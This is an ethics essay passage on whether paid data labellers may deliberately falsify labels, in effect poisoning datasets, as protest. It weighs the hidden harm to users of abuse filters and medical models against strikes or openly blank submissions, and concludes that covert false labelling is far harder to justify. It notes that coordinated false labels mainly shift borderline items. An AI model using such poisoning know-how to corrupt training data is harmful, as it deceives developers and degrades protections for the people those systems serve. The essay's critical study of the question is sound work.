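Users of a model may suffer most from false labels, although they have no part in the dispute. Suppose a classifier checks a million comments a day, of which 50,000 are abusive. If false labels cause it to miss an extra 10% of the abuse, 5,000 more abusive comments reach readers every day. The developer may not notice for months, and the delay harms the people those comments target.

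Vincent and colleagues warn of this harm in systems that block hate speech, help disabled people or support medical decisions. They describe data poisoning as inherently deceptive, and say that whether people see it as political dissent or sabotage depends on the society and the case. In the United States, data poisoning may break laws on fraud or computer misuse. Mechanical Turk workers had promised to supply "complete and accurate information", so falsifying labels would also have breached their agreement.

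One defence of altering labels is that workers may have no other way to be heard. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could keep labels they had refused to pay for, and workers had no effective appeal. This gives workers a reason to resist the requester, but it doesn't justify exposing a patient to a worse medical model. The damage is also hard to limit. A coordinated group has most influence over items that divide other labellers, so false labels for abuse would mainly affect borderline comments, where the people targeted already have the least protection.

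Withholding labels can also harm users, for example by delaying an improvement to a safety filter. But the developer knows the labels are missing and can postpone the release, warn users or settle the dispute. False labels are hidden, so the developer has no chance to protect users from them. A strike is therefore much easier to justify than false labelling, at least when workers give enough notice to prevent immediate danger.

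Vincent and colleagues also point out that people can deliberately supply data so obviously useless that the company has to delete it. Labellers could do something similar by submitting blank answers with a note explaining the protest. This would not deceive anyone and would do little harm to users, but on Mechanical Turk it would have given the requester good reason to reject every task.

A labeller may also disagree with the label itself. The worker whose instructions did not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful might have protected users by marking it as hateful anyway. That would be an honest judgment, unlike a false label used as a bargaining threat, though the requester would mark both as errors. Telling the requester about the disagreement would still be better, but the platform gave workers no way to suggest changes to the categories.
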